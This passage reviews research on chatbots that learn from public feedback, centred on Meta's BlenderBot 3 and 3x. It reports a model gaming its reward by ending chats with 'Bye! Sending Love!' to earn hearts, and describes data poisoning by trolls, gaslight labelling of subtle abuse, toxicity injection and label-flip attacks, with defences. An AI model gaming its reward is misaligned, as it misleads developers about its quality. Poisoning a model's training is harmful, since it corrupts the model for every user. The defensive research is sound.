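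Xu and colleagues also thought the design of the page affected how people behaved. They compared BlenderBot 3 with LIGHT, a text adventure game in which Meta's researchers asked people to play a character and scored them on how well they did it. Most players behaved well and rarely talked about the other character being a chatbot. BlenderBot 3 was also supposed to play a human character, but a permanent banner reminded users that the system had faults and that their feedback could help fix them. This honest warning may also have encouraged people to look for the faults.

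In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) found that giving the chatbot an abstract human-like appearance significantly affected how users perceived it, and that explaining its answers might affect how much feedback they gave. Xu and colleagues drew on the same research when they suggested that a friendly face can encourage friendly conversations. But a human character can also attract its own kind of abuse, as Scatter Lab found with Luda.

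## Can a chatbot learn from users when some of them are trying to corrupt it?

A chatbot can learn from users if the developer can tell honest feedback from dishonest. In experiments at Meta, half of the simulated users gave mostly false feedback, and filtering cut a safety classifier's error rate from 31 per cent to 12 per cent. But no filter helped against trolls who submitted only subtly abusive messages and labelled them all safe.

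The problem is older than public chatbots. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from examples, and showed that an attacker with access to only 1 per cent of its training messages could make it useless. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) surveyed later attacks, including those in which people misuse feedback buttons to get a competitor's harmless content classified as abusive.

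### Simulating the trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides users into helpers, who give honest input, and trolls, who are careless or malicious. It introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark for comparing ways to learn from a mixture of the two. In SafetyMix, a classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels that users supply. A similar classifier screened BlenderBot 3's messages. If trolls trained such a classifier to accept an insult, the chatbot would lose one of its main protections against sending it.

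SafetyMix uses simulated users, but their messages were written by people. The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that paid workers had written for an earlier safety project. Half of the pool was ordinary messages. The workers had written the other half to be hard to classify, for example by making a message offensive without using swear words. Each experiment used 200 training messages, about ten per simulated user, and another 24 to decide when to stop training. The researchers kept these numbers small because the task would otherwise have been too easy.

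In the main experiments, half of the users were helpers, who submitted ordinary messages and labelled them correctly. The other half were trolls of a single type.

| Type of troll | Messages submitted | Labels given |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary troll | Ordinary, both safe and unsafe | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Hard to classify, both safe and unsafe | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, both safe and unsafe | Random 80% of the time, so wrong about 40% of the time |
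| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard, both safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard, both safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Hard to classify and unsafe | Always "safe" |

Ju and colleagues then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. They gave the two kinds equal weight, so a classifier that classified every message as safe would have an error rate of 50 per cent, not 10 per cent.

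### Finding suspect labels

Ju and colleagues used cross-validation to look for false labels, because a model trained on all the labels may memorise the false ones and then predict them. They divided the training messages into groups, trained a model on all the groups except one, and used it to predict the labels of the group they had left out. They repeated this for each group and treated a label as suspect if it differed from the prediction.

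Learning from users can work even when half of them are ordinary trolls. The helpers supply half of the labels, all of them correct, and a fifth of the trolls' labels are also correct, so 60 per cent are correct overall. The false labels also contradict the correct ones, so a model trained to fit a consistent pattern will more often learn the true one.

The simplest response to a suspect label is to remove the message from the training data. The developer can also keep the message and flip its label. A third method, soft bootstrapping, replaces each label during training with a blend of that label and the model's current prediction, so that implausible labels have less influence.

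These methods judge each message separately, although someone who lies about one message will probably lie about others. Ju and colleagues therefore also tried discarding everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions more often than a set limit. This discards the 20 per cent of labels that an ordinary troll gets right, and it keeps all the false labels from a troll who stays under the limit. They also combined the two approaches, discarding the worst users and then removing suspect messages from everyone else.

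### Scoring a message by its author's record

The researchers' last method gives each message a score that depends partly on the message and partly on the person who submitted it:

score = αf + (1 − α)g

f = yp + (1 − y)(1 − p)

Here y is the user's label, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and p is the cross-validation model's estimate of the probability that the message is unsafe. The value f is the model's estimate of the probability that the user's label is right, so it equals p if the user chose "unsafe" and 1 − p if the user chose "safe". The average f of the same user's other messages is g, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the message itself gets. The developer removes every message whose score falls below a chosen threshold.

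In an invented example, a user labels "not bad, for someone like you" as safe, and the model estimates a 40 per cent chance that it is unsafe. Then y is 0, p is 0.4 and f is 0.6. Let α and the threshold both be 0.5. If the user's other messages average 0.25, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.425, and the developer removes the message. If they average 0.9, the score is 0.75 and the message stays. A filter based only on f would have kept the message in both cases.

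When α is 1, the formula doesn't use the user's record at all. Ju and colleagues write in one place that this happens when α is 0, but that contradicts their formula, so they probably swapped the two weights there.

### How well the filters worked

The table gives the classifier's error rate, in per cent, after training with each method.

| Method | Helpers only | Ordinary | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
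|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4 | 31 | 29 | 21 | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| Flip suspect labels | 6 | 23 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| Remove suspect messages | 5 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4 | 24 | 28 | 16 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Remove suspect users | 6 | 23 | 23 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 38 |
| Remove suspect users and messages | 5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Score with the user's record | 4 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
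| Perfect removal | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

With ordinary trolls and no defence, the error rate was 31 per cent. Removing suspect messages reduced it to 19 per cent, and removing both suspect users and messages reduced it to 12 per cent. Even if the developer knew which data to remove (last row), the error rate would be 8 per cent instead of 4, because fewer messages would be left to learn from. The combined method therefore achieved about five-sixths of the possible improvement.

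It did so while discarding many correctly labelled messages. It caught 83 per cent of the ordinary trolls' false labels, but only 54 per cent of the messages it removed had false labels. Removing suspect users was more precise, at 67 per cent, but it caught fewer false labels and left the classifier with almost twice as many errors. In this benchmark, missing a false label seems to have done more harm than losing a correct one.

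A developer whose chatbot has few trolls might still prefer the softer score, which did no measurable harm when all users were honest, while the combined method raised the error rate from 4 to 5 per cent. However, the training sets were tiny and the researchers averaged only five or ten runs, so a difference of one or two points may be chance. Few public chatbots will have trolls as half of their users, and with fewer trolls a filter has less damage to undo.

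### Why gaslight trolls defeated every filter

With no defence, the classifier had an error rate of 21 per cent against gaslight trolls. Soft bootstrapping left that rate unchanged, and every other method raised it.

In the earlier example of Pip, the town council's chatbot, pranksters could avoid the word "thieves" by telling people to count their change in Ashby. A gaslight troll would submit many messages like this and label them all safe. Helpers in SafetyMix submit only ordinary messages, so the training data contains no correctly labelled messages of this kind. When cross-validation checks one of the troll's messages, it uses a model trained on his other messages and those of similar trolls. That model has learned that such remarks are safe, so it also labels the message safe.

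The same model may also have learned to classify abuse as safe when helpers correctly label it unsafe. Removing suspect messages eliminated only 12 per cent of the gaslight trolls' false labels, and 71 per cent of the removed messages had correct labels. The error rate rose to 31 per cent because the method mostly removed labels that countered the trolls' false ones.

The filter that removed users eliminated 63 per cent of the false labels and no correct ones, yet the error rate rose to 38 per cent. Ju and colleagues do not explain this. One possibility is that the trolls had also labelled some of the 24 messages used to decide when to stop training, and that the filter did not correct those labels well.

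The 21 per cent error rate may also understate the harm gaslight trolls do. They mainly train the classifier to accept subtle abuse, but all the test messages were ordinary. A test on subtle abuse could have shown a much higher error rate.

Developers can create the same problem without any user giving false feedback if they treat unflagged messages as safe. Most of BlenderBot 3's conversations contained no feedback. If a developer labeled all unflagged messages in such conversations "safe", the
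 training data would include every unflagged insult under that label, and a troll would only have to type one. The insults that a keyword filter misses will be subtle, such as the euphemisms that Lee Luda's users shared on forums.

To break this pattern, the developer needs people the trolls do not control to correctly label some of the subtle messages. Paid annotators could do this, but someone would first have to find the messages. Ju and colleagues did not test how many labels would be needed.

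### A check on BlenderBot 3's users

The researchers also tried their approach on 527 messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Three paid workers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority decided. Because users had not labelled their own messages, there was no feedback to check. The researchers instead tested whether a safety classifier they had already trained on other data found bad messages more accurately when it also considered the person's other messages.

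It did, for several values of α. This supports the idea that people who send one bad message tend to send more. The result is weaker evidence that the filters would work on real feedback, because the test contained no false labels and a message could count as bad just for being off topic. The researchers also did not train a chatbot on the messages the filter kept.

### When the trolls agree with one another

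Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, raised two objections to cross-validation. It takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to train several models just to check the labels. It also relies on helpers to set the pattern that labels are checked against, and a large group of trolls can set it instead by coordinating their answers.

He borrowed a solution from automated essay scoring, where several people grade each essay and some are stricter than others. In his version, several users label each message. Latent class analysis, a statistical method, then estimates which messages belong together and how each user tends to label them, without using the text of the messages.

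The analysis assumes that messages fall into two groups, A and B. It starts with a rough division and estimates how often each user calls the messages in each group unsafe. It then uses those estimates to recalculate which group each message probably belongs to, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. In Ilagan's illustration, one user calls 91 per cent of group A safe and 86 per cent of group B unsafe. Another calls 35 per cent of group A safe and 73 per cent of group B safe. If A is the safe group, the first user is a helper and the second is a troll.

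With this method, a developer learns nothing from a troll who answers at random but a lot from one who is nearly always wrong. If a troll gives the wrong label 95 per cent of the time, the developer can reverse his answers and be right 95 per cent of the time.

Ilagan tested this on 200 messages and 50 simulated users, with five users labelling each message. Either 50 or 90 per cent of the users were trolls, and the rest were helpers, who made mistakes 5 per cent of the time. For either 80 or 95 per cent of their labels, "diligent" trolls deliberately gave the wrong label and "lazy" trolls chose at random. The method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy when 90 per cent of the users were diligent trolls who lied 95 per cent of the time. It did badly when the same share of users were lazy trolls, and sometimes did worse than a simple majority vote.

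A majority vote would almost always have failed against the diligent trolls. About 86 per cent of the labels would be wrong, so a majority of five would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. But Ilagan did not compare his method with the filters that Ju and colleagues had proposed, because he lacked the computing power. He argued that the filters would also have failed against a false consensus, which seems likely given how gaslight trolls defeated them.

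The method can't determine from the labels alone which group of messages is safe. If everyone's answers were reversed, helpers and trolls would change places. Ilagan assumed that the larger group is safe, which is reasonable for a chatbot's own replies, since most of them should be safe, but riskier for messages that users supply. In SafetyMix, gaslight trolls contribute half of the messages, all of them unsafe, so a few unsafe messages from helpers would make the unsafe group larger. The method would then reverse every label and treat the helpers as trolls.

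However, asking several people to label each message would make gaslight trolling harder, because the troll would no longer be the only one labelling his messages and some of the others would recognise the abuse. The method also excludes users who give every message the same label, because it can only use people who have given both labels. Ilagan did not test this on gaslight trolls, so it is unclear how well it would work.

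The larger practical difficulty is getting enough labels. Each simulated user labelled about 20 messages, but most of BlenderBot 3's users rated nothing. Users would also have to read parts of other people's conversations, which raises the kind of privacy concern that led people to sue Scatter Lab.

Ilagan also assumed that every message has one correct label. People often disagree sincerely about what is offensive, and some may exaggerate to make a chatbot share their views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a training method that does not pay people to be honest but is intended to be robust when they misreport their preferences to influence the model.

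### New accounts and patient attackers

Each simulated user in SafetyMix had about ten messages, which is enough to judge the user. A new user has no other messages, so g in the formula is undefined. A troll can avoid building up a record by opening a new account for every message, and the developer must then judge each message on its own again.

Judging users on a short record is also unfair to honest people. Suppose the model wrongly disagrees with a helper's labels 20 per cent of the time, and the developer removes anyone whose labels it disputes more than half the time. After three messages, the helper has about a 10 per cent chance of being over the limit. After ten, the chance is less than 1 per cent. The developer could ignore new users' feedback until those users have a longer record, but most people who try a chatbot for an afternoon would never reach that point.

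Patient attackers have the opposite advantage. Suppose again that α and the threshold are both 0.5, and that an attacker's honest labels have an f of 0.9 and his false ones an f of 0.2. If he submits 100 messages, he can give 15 of them false labels and all 15 will pass, because the 85 honest ones give him a good record. All 15 would fail if they were judged separately. SafetyMix doesn't include anyone like this, because its ordinary trolls lie 80 per cent of the time.

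The combined method would do better here because it also removes suspect messages from users who have stayed under the limit. To get past it, the attacker would need false labels that each look plausible on their own, like a gaslight troll's.

Limiting how much any account can contribute would make both kinds of attack harder, and the developer may not lose much by it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people's complaints about chatbot answers, taken from a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. When someone asked for a correction, a model rewrote the answer, and the researchers trained it to prefer the new version. Data from 1,268 people who each contributed a few conversations gave better results than the same amount of data from ten people.

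Jin and colleagues also measured how much filtering mattered. They discarded poor examples using a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score the quality of replies. Without this step, training on users' feedback improved the chatbot by 2.5 points in a test based on real users' requests and 3.3 points on standard benchmarks. With it, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. The bad data in these experiments came from careless requests, harmful feedback and people who contradicted themselves, not from an attack, so a developer has good reason to filter even without organised trolls.

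### When training happens again and again

Ju and colleagues trained their classifier once. They noted that a chatbot that keeps learning would go through many rounds of training, and they did not know whether its errors would accumulate or correct themselves. Errors could accumulate if the developer uses each new model to check the next batch of labels. If a few of the remarks about Ashby get through in the first month labeled "safe", the next model will be slightly less likely to label such remarks unsafe, and more will get through in the second. Errors could also decrease if helpers keep submitting corrections and the filter retains enough of them.

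*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, by Weeks and colleagues (2023), describes attacks on this kind of repeated training. Software agents built on language models pose as ordinary users and hold toxic conversations, which are then used in the next training cycle. Several existing defences were significantly less effective against attackers who adapted to them.

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025) repeated these attacks against a new defence. The system uses a language model to detect toxic exchanges in the training data, then replaces each toxic reply with a harmless one instead of deleting the exchange. It trains the chatbot on the repaired data, then trains it again on pairs of toxic and harmless replies to make it more likely to produce the harmless version and less likely to produce the toxic one.

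| Defence | Toxic replies to toxic messages | Toxic replies to harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 13.8% |
| Earlier filter | 18.1% | 1.7% |
| Optimus | 0.6% | 0.02% |

These results come from one small chatbot, but they suggest a way around a weakness of filters, which have to catch nearly every bad example because the model learns from any they miss. Optimus also trains the chatbot against the examples it catches, and the chatbot can apply that training to similar examples the detector missed.

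The detector still has to catch a reasonable share of toxic messages. In another test, on Meta's Llama 2 model, Cheruvu and colleagues weakened the detector so that it found only 15 per cent of the most common category of toxic messages. The chatbot then gave toxic replies 46 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent with no defence and 13 per cent when nobody had attacked it. They cited this test as evidence that Optimus tolerates extremely biased detectors. That claim is fair for the two less common categories, where the rate stayed close to 13 per cent, but a gaslight troll would aim for whichever category the detector was worst at.

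*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyzes how much damage repeated false feedback can do to a system that learns from one human comparison at a time. It proves that if an attacker can falsify at most C of K comparisons, the total loss from learning with the paper's method grows roughly in proportion to √K + C, leaving out constants and smaller terms. The √K term is the normal loss from learning with limited data, and the C term is the loss the attacker adds.

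The average loss per comparison is therefore about 1/√K + C/K. If an attacker can submit only 1,000 false comparisons, their average effect shrinks as more honest people use the system. If trolls always make up a tenth of the users, C grows as fast as K and their average effect does not shrink. The proof assumes a simplified model of people's preferences that real conversations may not fit.

A small drop in a model's average score can also hide serious harm on one subject. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a single user's prompts and ratings can make a language model state invented facts to everyone. If the model is wrong about only one person or one medicine, its average score will hardly change.

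Researchers have studied deliberate attacks less than honest mistakes, at least for batch retraining. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that most defences for training on a fixed set of preferences assume random errors, and proposes a defence against an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) covers online learning and gives a way to calculate how much damage an attacker could do by changing tactics during training. Its experiments include a simple reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness.

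### Leaving the trolls in

Meta has also tried using feedback without removing the trolls. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot users would mark with a heart. They then trained a chatbot to produce such replies.

People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it was right to refuse. The reward model therefore sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. The researchers tried using a small safety classifier to filter out the examples responsible, but this made little difference. They kept the adversarial examples and added a second reward model for safety, trained on the judgements of expert annotators. A third reward model scored helpfulness.

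A separate safety model limits trolls in a different way from filtering. Trolls can use hearts to change what the chatbot learns about popularity, but they can't change the safety model's standards because the public does not supply its training data. If a gaslight troll gives a heart to every subtle insult, those hearts would still have to outweigh the safety model's penalty for insults, provided that the model detects them.

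The protection depends on how much weight the developer gives each score. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 per cent more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. It also started ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts without improving its answers.

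## Did training on users' conversations improve BlenderBot?

Training on users' conversations improved BlenderBot, at least in Meta's own tests. In June 2023 Xu and colleagues presented BlenderBot 3x, which they had trained on conversations from the public demo. Paid annotators judged 94.4 per cent of its replies good, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. But the new version learned mainly from the chatbot's own replies, which Meta had first labelled as good or bad. When the researchers trained a smaller model to copy what users typed, it got worse.

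### What a thumbs-down was worth

By 17 November 2022 users had given BlenderBot's replies 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The simplest way to use these would have been to encourage every reply that users liked and discourage every one they disliked. The researchers had annotators judge samples of the rated replies to find out how far they could trust the ratings.

| User's reaction | Replies that annotators judged good |
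|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.4% |

A developer who trusted every "inappropriate" flag would therefore have trained the chatbot to avoid nearly as many good replies as bad ones. Annotators judged 54.2 per cent of the flagged replies bad, about three times the 17.5 per cent for unrated replies. The flags were useful as hints, but far too unreliable to use as labels on their own.

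Trolls were not the main reason for the bad flags. Annotators judged that 50 per cent of the replies flagged as "inappropriate" in adversarial conversations were good, compared with 44 per cent in standard ones. For "off topic" and "nonsensical", they agreed slightly more often with flags from adversarial conversations. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that even hostile users gave a lot of genuine feedback. The comparison makes those users look slightly more reliable than they were, because the chatbot gave them worse replies and a careless flag was therefore more likely to hit a bad reply.

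### A model to label the rest

Annotators judged about 23,000 of the 5.2 million messages in the data. The researchers used these judgements and the public's ratings to train a reward model, which could then label all the other replies as good or bad. They tested it on messages on which all three annotators agreed.

| What the reward model trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public feedback | 80.7% |
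| Public feedback, after filtering out unreliable users | 82.0% |
| Paid annotations | 88.8% |
| Paid annotations and filtered public feedback | 89.2% |

Filtering out unreliable users gained only 1.3 points, much less than similar filters had gained in the experiments with simulated trolls. One likely reason is that most of the errors here were honest disagreements spread over many users. Many users had probably also left too few ratings to show whether they were reliable.

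Paid annotations were far more useful than public feedback. In a separate comparison, a reward model trained on 1,931 paid annotations reached 82.5 per cent accuracy, higher than one trained on about 80,000 public ratings. Each paid annotation usually combined three people's votes, but even a single vote was more useful than a dozen public ratings. When the researchers used all their annotations, adding the public ratings improved accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

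This test favours the annotators because it treats their judgments as correct. If users enjoyed a cheeky reply that annotators found off topic, a reward model that scored the reply highly would be marked wrong. The figures therefore show how well each kind of data predicts annotators' opinions. Nobody measured whether those opinions match what the public wants.

For most of the later experiments, the researchers also trained the reward model on existing collections of safe and unsafe messages. This raised its accuracy at classifying messages as safe or unsafe from 87.6 to 98.2 per cent, but lowered its accuracy at classifying replies as good or bad from 89.2 to 87.5 per cent.

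### How the Cringe loss works

A language model normally learns by imitation. Training makes each word of an example more likely to follow the words before it. This works for good replies, but a bad reply only shows the model what to avoid.

At the launch, Shuster and colleagues had described a method called Director, which adds a second part to the model to judge each word as it writes. For BlenderBot 3x, Meta used a newer method that leaves the model's structure alone. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, changed only the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. (CRINGE stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation".)

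In an invented example, a user asks what bees make, the chatbot replies "Bees make milk", and the reward model labels the reply bad. After "Bees make", the model gives every possible next word a score, and words with higher scores are more likely. Suppose "milk" scores 3 and "honey" scores 2. Nobody has told the system that "honey" is correct, so it picks an alternative at random from the model's own most likely next words, favouring the likelier ones. If it picks "honey", the loss is

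loss = log(1 + e^(bad word's score − alternative's score))

which comes to log(1 + e¹), or about 1.31. Training reduces this number by lowering the score of "milk" and raising that of "honey". Once "milk" scores 1 and "honey" scores 4, the loss is only about 0.05, and the model has little left to learn from this example.

The alternative word can be wrong too. If the system picks "cheese", training makes "cheese" more likely than "milk", which is no improvement. The loss also applies to every word of the bad reply, including "Bees" and "make", which aren't wrong. Ordinary training on good replies happens at the same time and should repair some of that damage.

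Adolphs and colleagues also repeat the process. The newly trained model writes fresh replies, a classifier labels them, and the model trains again with these replies added. The second round can correct mistakes the model learned in the first. In their experiments on general conversation, avoiding toxic replies and avoiding contradictions, the repeated version did best.

### Copying users made the chatbot worse

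Before training the full model, Xu and colleagues compared several ways of using the data on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. They measured the share of its replies that the reward model rated good and how much its wording overlapped with replies that members of the research lab had supplied, with more overlap counting as better.

| Training data | Rated good | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
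| Original small model | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Original plus other public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| The above, plus: | | |
| all users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| all the chatbot's messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| replies that users rated good or bad | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| replies labelled by a reward model trained on public feedback alone | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| only the replies that the full reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
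| replies that the full reward model labelled good or bad | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| the same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Training the model to write like the users lowered its score from 82.9 to 79.0 per cent. This is unsurprising, since annotators judged a third of the users' messages bad. Training it to copy the chatbot's own messages helped slightly, and labelling them first helped much more.

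Users' ratings were much more useful when they were used to train a reward model. Applied directly, they raised the score to 85.1 per cent but gave the worst word overlap of all. A reward model trained on the same kind of feedback raised the score to 89.5 per cent, close to the result with paid annotations. It could label millions of replies that nobody had rated and average out some of the users' mistakes, because one silly flag has little effect among thousands of sensible ones.

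Most of the first round's gain came from imitating good replies. Adding the bad ones with the Cringe loss moved the score by only 0.1 points, although it also improved the word overlap. The second round added another four points. (The paper's text repeats the figure 90.4 for the second round, but its table gives 94.5.)

These scores probably exaggerate the improvement. The same reward model was used to label the training data and score the results, so the chatbot could score higher by learning to write whatever replies the model rated highly, even when those ratings were wrong. Word overlap avoids this problem but is a crude measure, because two good replies to the same message may share few words. Both measures improved, which makes it more likely that the chatbot really got better.

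The other public dialogue datasets had not helped, even with the Cringe loss. Xu and colleagues suspected that those conversations were too different from the ones in the demo. If so, the public helped mainly by showing Meta what people say to a chatbot. The chatbot wrote the answers, and the annotators provided most of the judgements about which were good.

### Why copying players worked in LIGHT

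Three years earlier, Meta's researchers had found the reverse. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020), Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues trained chatbots on what people typed in LIGHT, the text adventure game. In each conversation, a player exchanged six messages with a chatbot playing another character.

The first chatbots had trained only on dialogues by paid workers. The researchers put them in the game, trained a second generation with about 51,000 examples from players, put those chatbots in the game too, and then trained a third generation with another 180,000 examples added. They tested each generation by having it pick a player's actual next message from 20 candidates. The first generation chose correctly 81.6 per cent of the time, the second 84.6 per cent and the third 87.6 per cent. Players were also slightly more likely to start another conversation after talking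 to a chatbot trained on players' messages.

Players' messages were also cheaper than dialogue from paid workers. Meta paid only for advertising, which cost about a fifth as much per message. Reaching the same accuracy with paid workers cost more than eight times as much as with players.

Even the conversations with the lowest scores for acting were useful, since removing them lowered accuracy from 87.1 to 86.7 per cent. A stricter filter lowered it to 85.4 per cent. Training to copy the chatbots' messages, which helped BlenderBot a little, worked badly here, giving an accuracy of 74.0 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent for copying the players.

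The most likely explanation is that a chatbot benefits more from copying whichever side writes better messages. In the BlenderBot demo, annotators judged 83.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages good, but only 66.3 per cent of the users'. LIGHT's chatbots were much smaller, and their messages often didn't fit their assigned character or location, while its players earned stars, badges and a place on a leaderboard for staying in character.

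Both sides of a LIGHT conversation also played characters, such as a knight and a thief, so each could learn from how the other talked. BlenderBot's users often interrogated it instead, so a chatbot that copied them might start conversations by asking people what they think of Mark Zuckerberg.

Some of the contrast between LIGHT and BlenderBot comes from their tests. LIGHT's test used players' messages as the right answers, and only those from players who had acted well, while BlenderBot's test graded the model on the replies a chatbot should give. Each test therefore favoured the side of the conversation that the researchers ended up copying.

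LIGHT was also less risky than BlenderBot. It used retrieval chatbots, which choose from stored replies, so the researchers could check every reply for offensive language beforehand. Players used the word "stab" more than eight times as often as paid workers had. A threat to stab someone would have made the news if it came from BlenderBot, but it harms nobody when it comes from a thief in a fantasy village.

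### Teaching the chatbot when to decline

Training improved BlenderBot's replies but did not make them safer. Xu and colleagues gave the small models real conversations from the demo, sorted into four groups from harmless to most hostile, and used a safety classifier to check what the models wrote next. In the most hostile group, the classifier rated 64.2 per cent of the original model's replies as safe, compared with 59.8 per cent after training on replies that the reward model had labelled good and bad.

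The researchers suggested two reasons. The reward model's labels reflected many things besides safety, so a reply could be labelled good for being fluent and on topic. Some replies it labelled good were also unsafe, and the chatbot learned to imitate them.

They then tried several ways of adding lessons about safety.

| Small model | Rated good | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
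| Original | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Trained on labelled replies | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| The above, plus: | | |
| unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| one stock refusal | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| refusals that name the topic | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| refusals that name the topic, and examples of when not to refuse | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Using unsafe replies only as bad examples often made the model incoherent. The researchers thought it had learned what to avoid on sensitive subjects without learning what to say instead. They then replaced each unsafe reply in the training data with a polite suggestion to change the subject. When every replacement was the same sentence, the model became almost perfectly safe but was almost useless, because it changed the subject in harmless conversations too.

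Naming the topic in the refusal helped the model connect refusals with particular subjects. The last step was to add harmless conversations with refusals as the bad examples, and to use the Cringe loss to discourage such refusals. The resulting model still scored 90.4 per cent and gave safe replies to nearly all the hostile messages.

Microsoft's Zo had also needed examples of acceptable conversations, because its blocklist specified only what to refuse. A model trained on both acceptable and unacceptable examples can in principle learn that "Muslim" is an ordinary word in one conversation and part of an attack in another, but only if the labels are right. If the safety classifier wrongly flags harmless conversations about Islam, training will teach the chatbot to avoid them.

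The safety figures have a similar weakness to the quality scores, because the same classifier selected the unsafe training examples and scored the results. In the safety tests, the finished models replied to hostile messages that people had already sent to BlenderBot 3, so no user could adapt to the refusals and look for a way round them.

Meta had built this classifier by retraining the demo's old one on annotated messages from the demo. Its score for finding unsafe messages in the demo data rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The comparison puts the old classifier at a disadvantage, because unsafe replies reached the data only if it had missed them. On three older test sets, the new version did about as well as the old one. On a fourth, which people had written to fool such classifiers, the score fell from 86 to 79. Xu and colleagues described performance on the older sets as unaffected, but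 a drop on messages written to fool the classifier matters for a chatbot that trolls will use.

### BlenderBot 3x against BlenderBot 3

For the full model, the researchers labelled the demo's replies with both the reward model and the new safety classifier. They dropped uncertain labels and added simple rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, which the reward model had overlooked. They also discarded replies labelled good if the user had sent unsafe messages in the conversation, but replies labelled bad could stay. An openly abusive user could therefore contribute only examples of what to avoid, but this check would not have caught a troll who stayed polite.

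They trained the model in three rounds and had annotators judge its replies in 213 conversations that the reward model had not trained on.

| Model | Good | Inappropriate | Off topic | Nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| After one round | 88.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| After two rounds | 90.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| After three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

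The overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if annotators had judged only one reply per conversation, a nine-point gap would be about three times the expected sampling error. The improvement is also stronger evidence than the small models' scores, because people judged the replies.

However, the researchers used only conversations they considered safe, so the result doesn't show how BlenderBot 3x would have coped with the users who attacked its predecessor. Xu and colleagues claim that it gave safer replies in challenging situations, but their main evidence comes from the small models. They don't mention the refusals that had worked so well when they describe training the full model, so it is unclear whether BlenderBot 3x learned them.

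Safe conversations are, however, the right way to test whether abusive users had corrupted the new model for everyone else. The old and new versions answered the same kind of harmless messages, and the one trained on the demo's data gave fewer inappropriate replies. If trolls did any general damage, the benefits of training outweighed it. A false claim planted on a single subject could still have gone unnoticed in 213 conversations.

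Meta also put BlenderBot 3x in the public demo and compared users' feedback over a total of 957 conversations. Users liked 3.47 per cent of its replies, compared with 2.12 per cent for BlenderBot 3, and disliked 1.40 per cent, compared with 1.63 per cent. They flagged 0.07 per cent as inappropriate, compared with 0.15 per cent. That is a fall from about nine flags to four, if the two versions had equal shares of the conversations and these were as long as earlier ones. The differences in flags and dislikes are both small enough to be chance. The extra likes are more convincing, although a few enthusiastic users could account for many of them.

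Both versions in this trial used the new safety classifier. The comparison therefore doesn't measure any improvement from the classifier, and the original demo may have been worse than the BlenderBot 3 tested here.

### What became of the demo and its data

Meta kept its promise to publish the conversations. The release contains more than 353,000 of them, with about six million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. On the project's website, Xu and colleagues also offer filtered versions that leave out everyone who ever set off a safety classifier, so other researchers can choose whether to include the trolls' conversations.

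Meta had also promised updated copies of the model. The website provides the data and the code for the Cringe loss, but doesn't list a download for BlenderBot 3x.

It is unclear when the demo ended, and Meta does not appear to have announced a date. The project page by Shuster and colleagues still described it as live in September 2025, but the page may not have been updated for years. The code for ParlAI, the software Meta's researchers had used to build their chatbots, has been read-only since its owner archived it on 3 November 2023, five months after the BlenderBot 3x paper. BlenderBot 3x was still the newest BlenderBot on ParlAI's list of projects in July 2026. Meta had planned to keep collecting conversations, retraining the chatbot and putting it back online, but it seems to have completed that cycle in public only once.

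## Do chatbots now in use still learn from their users?

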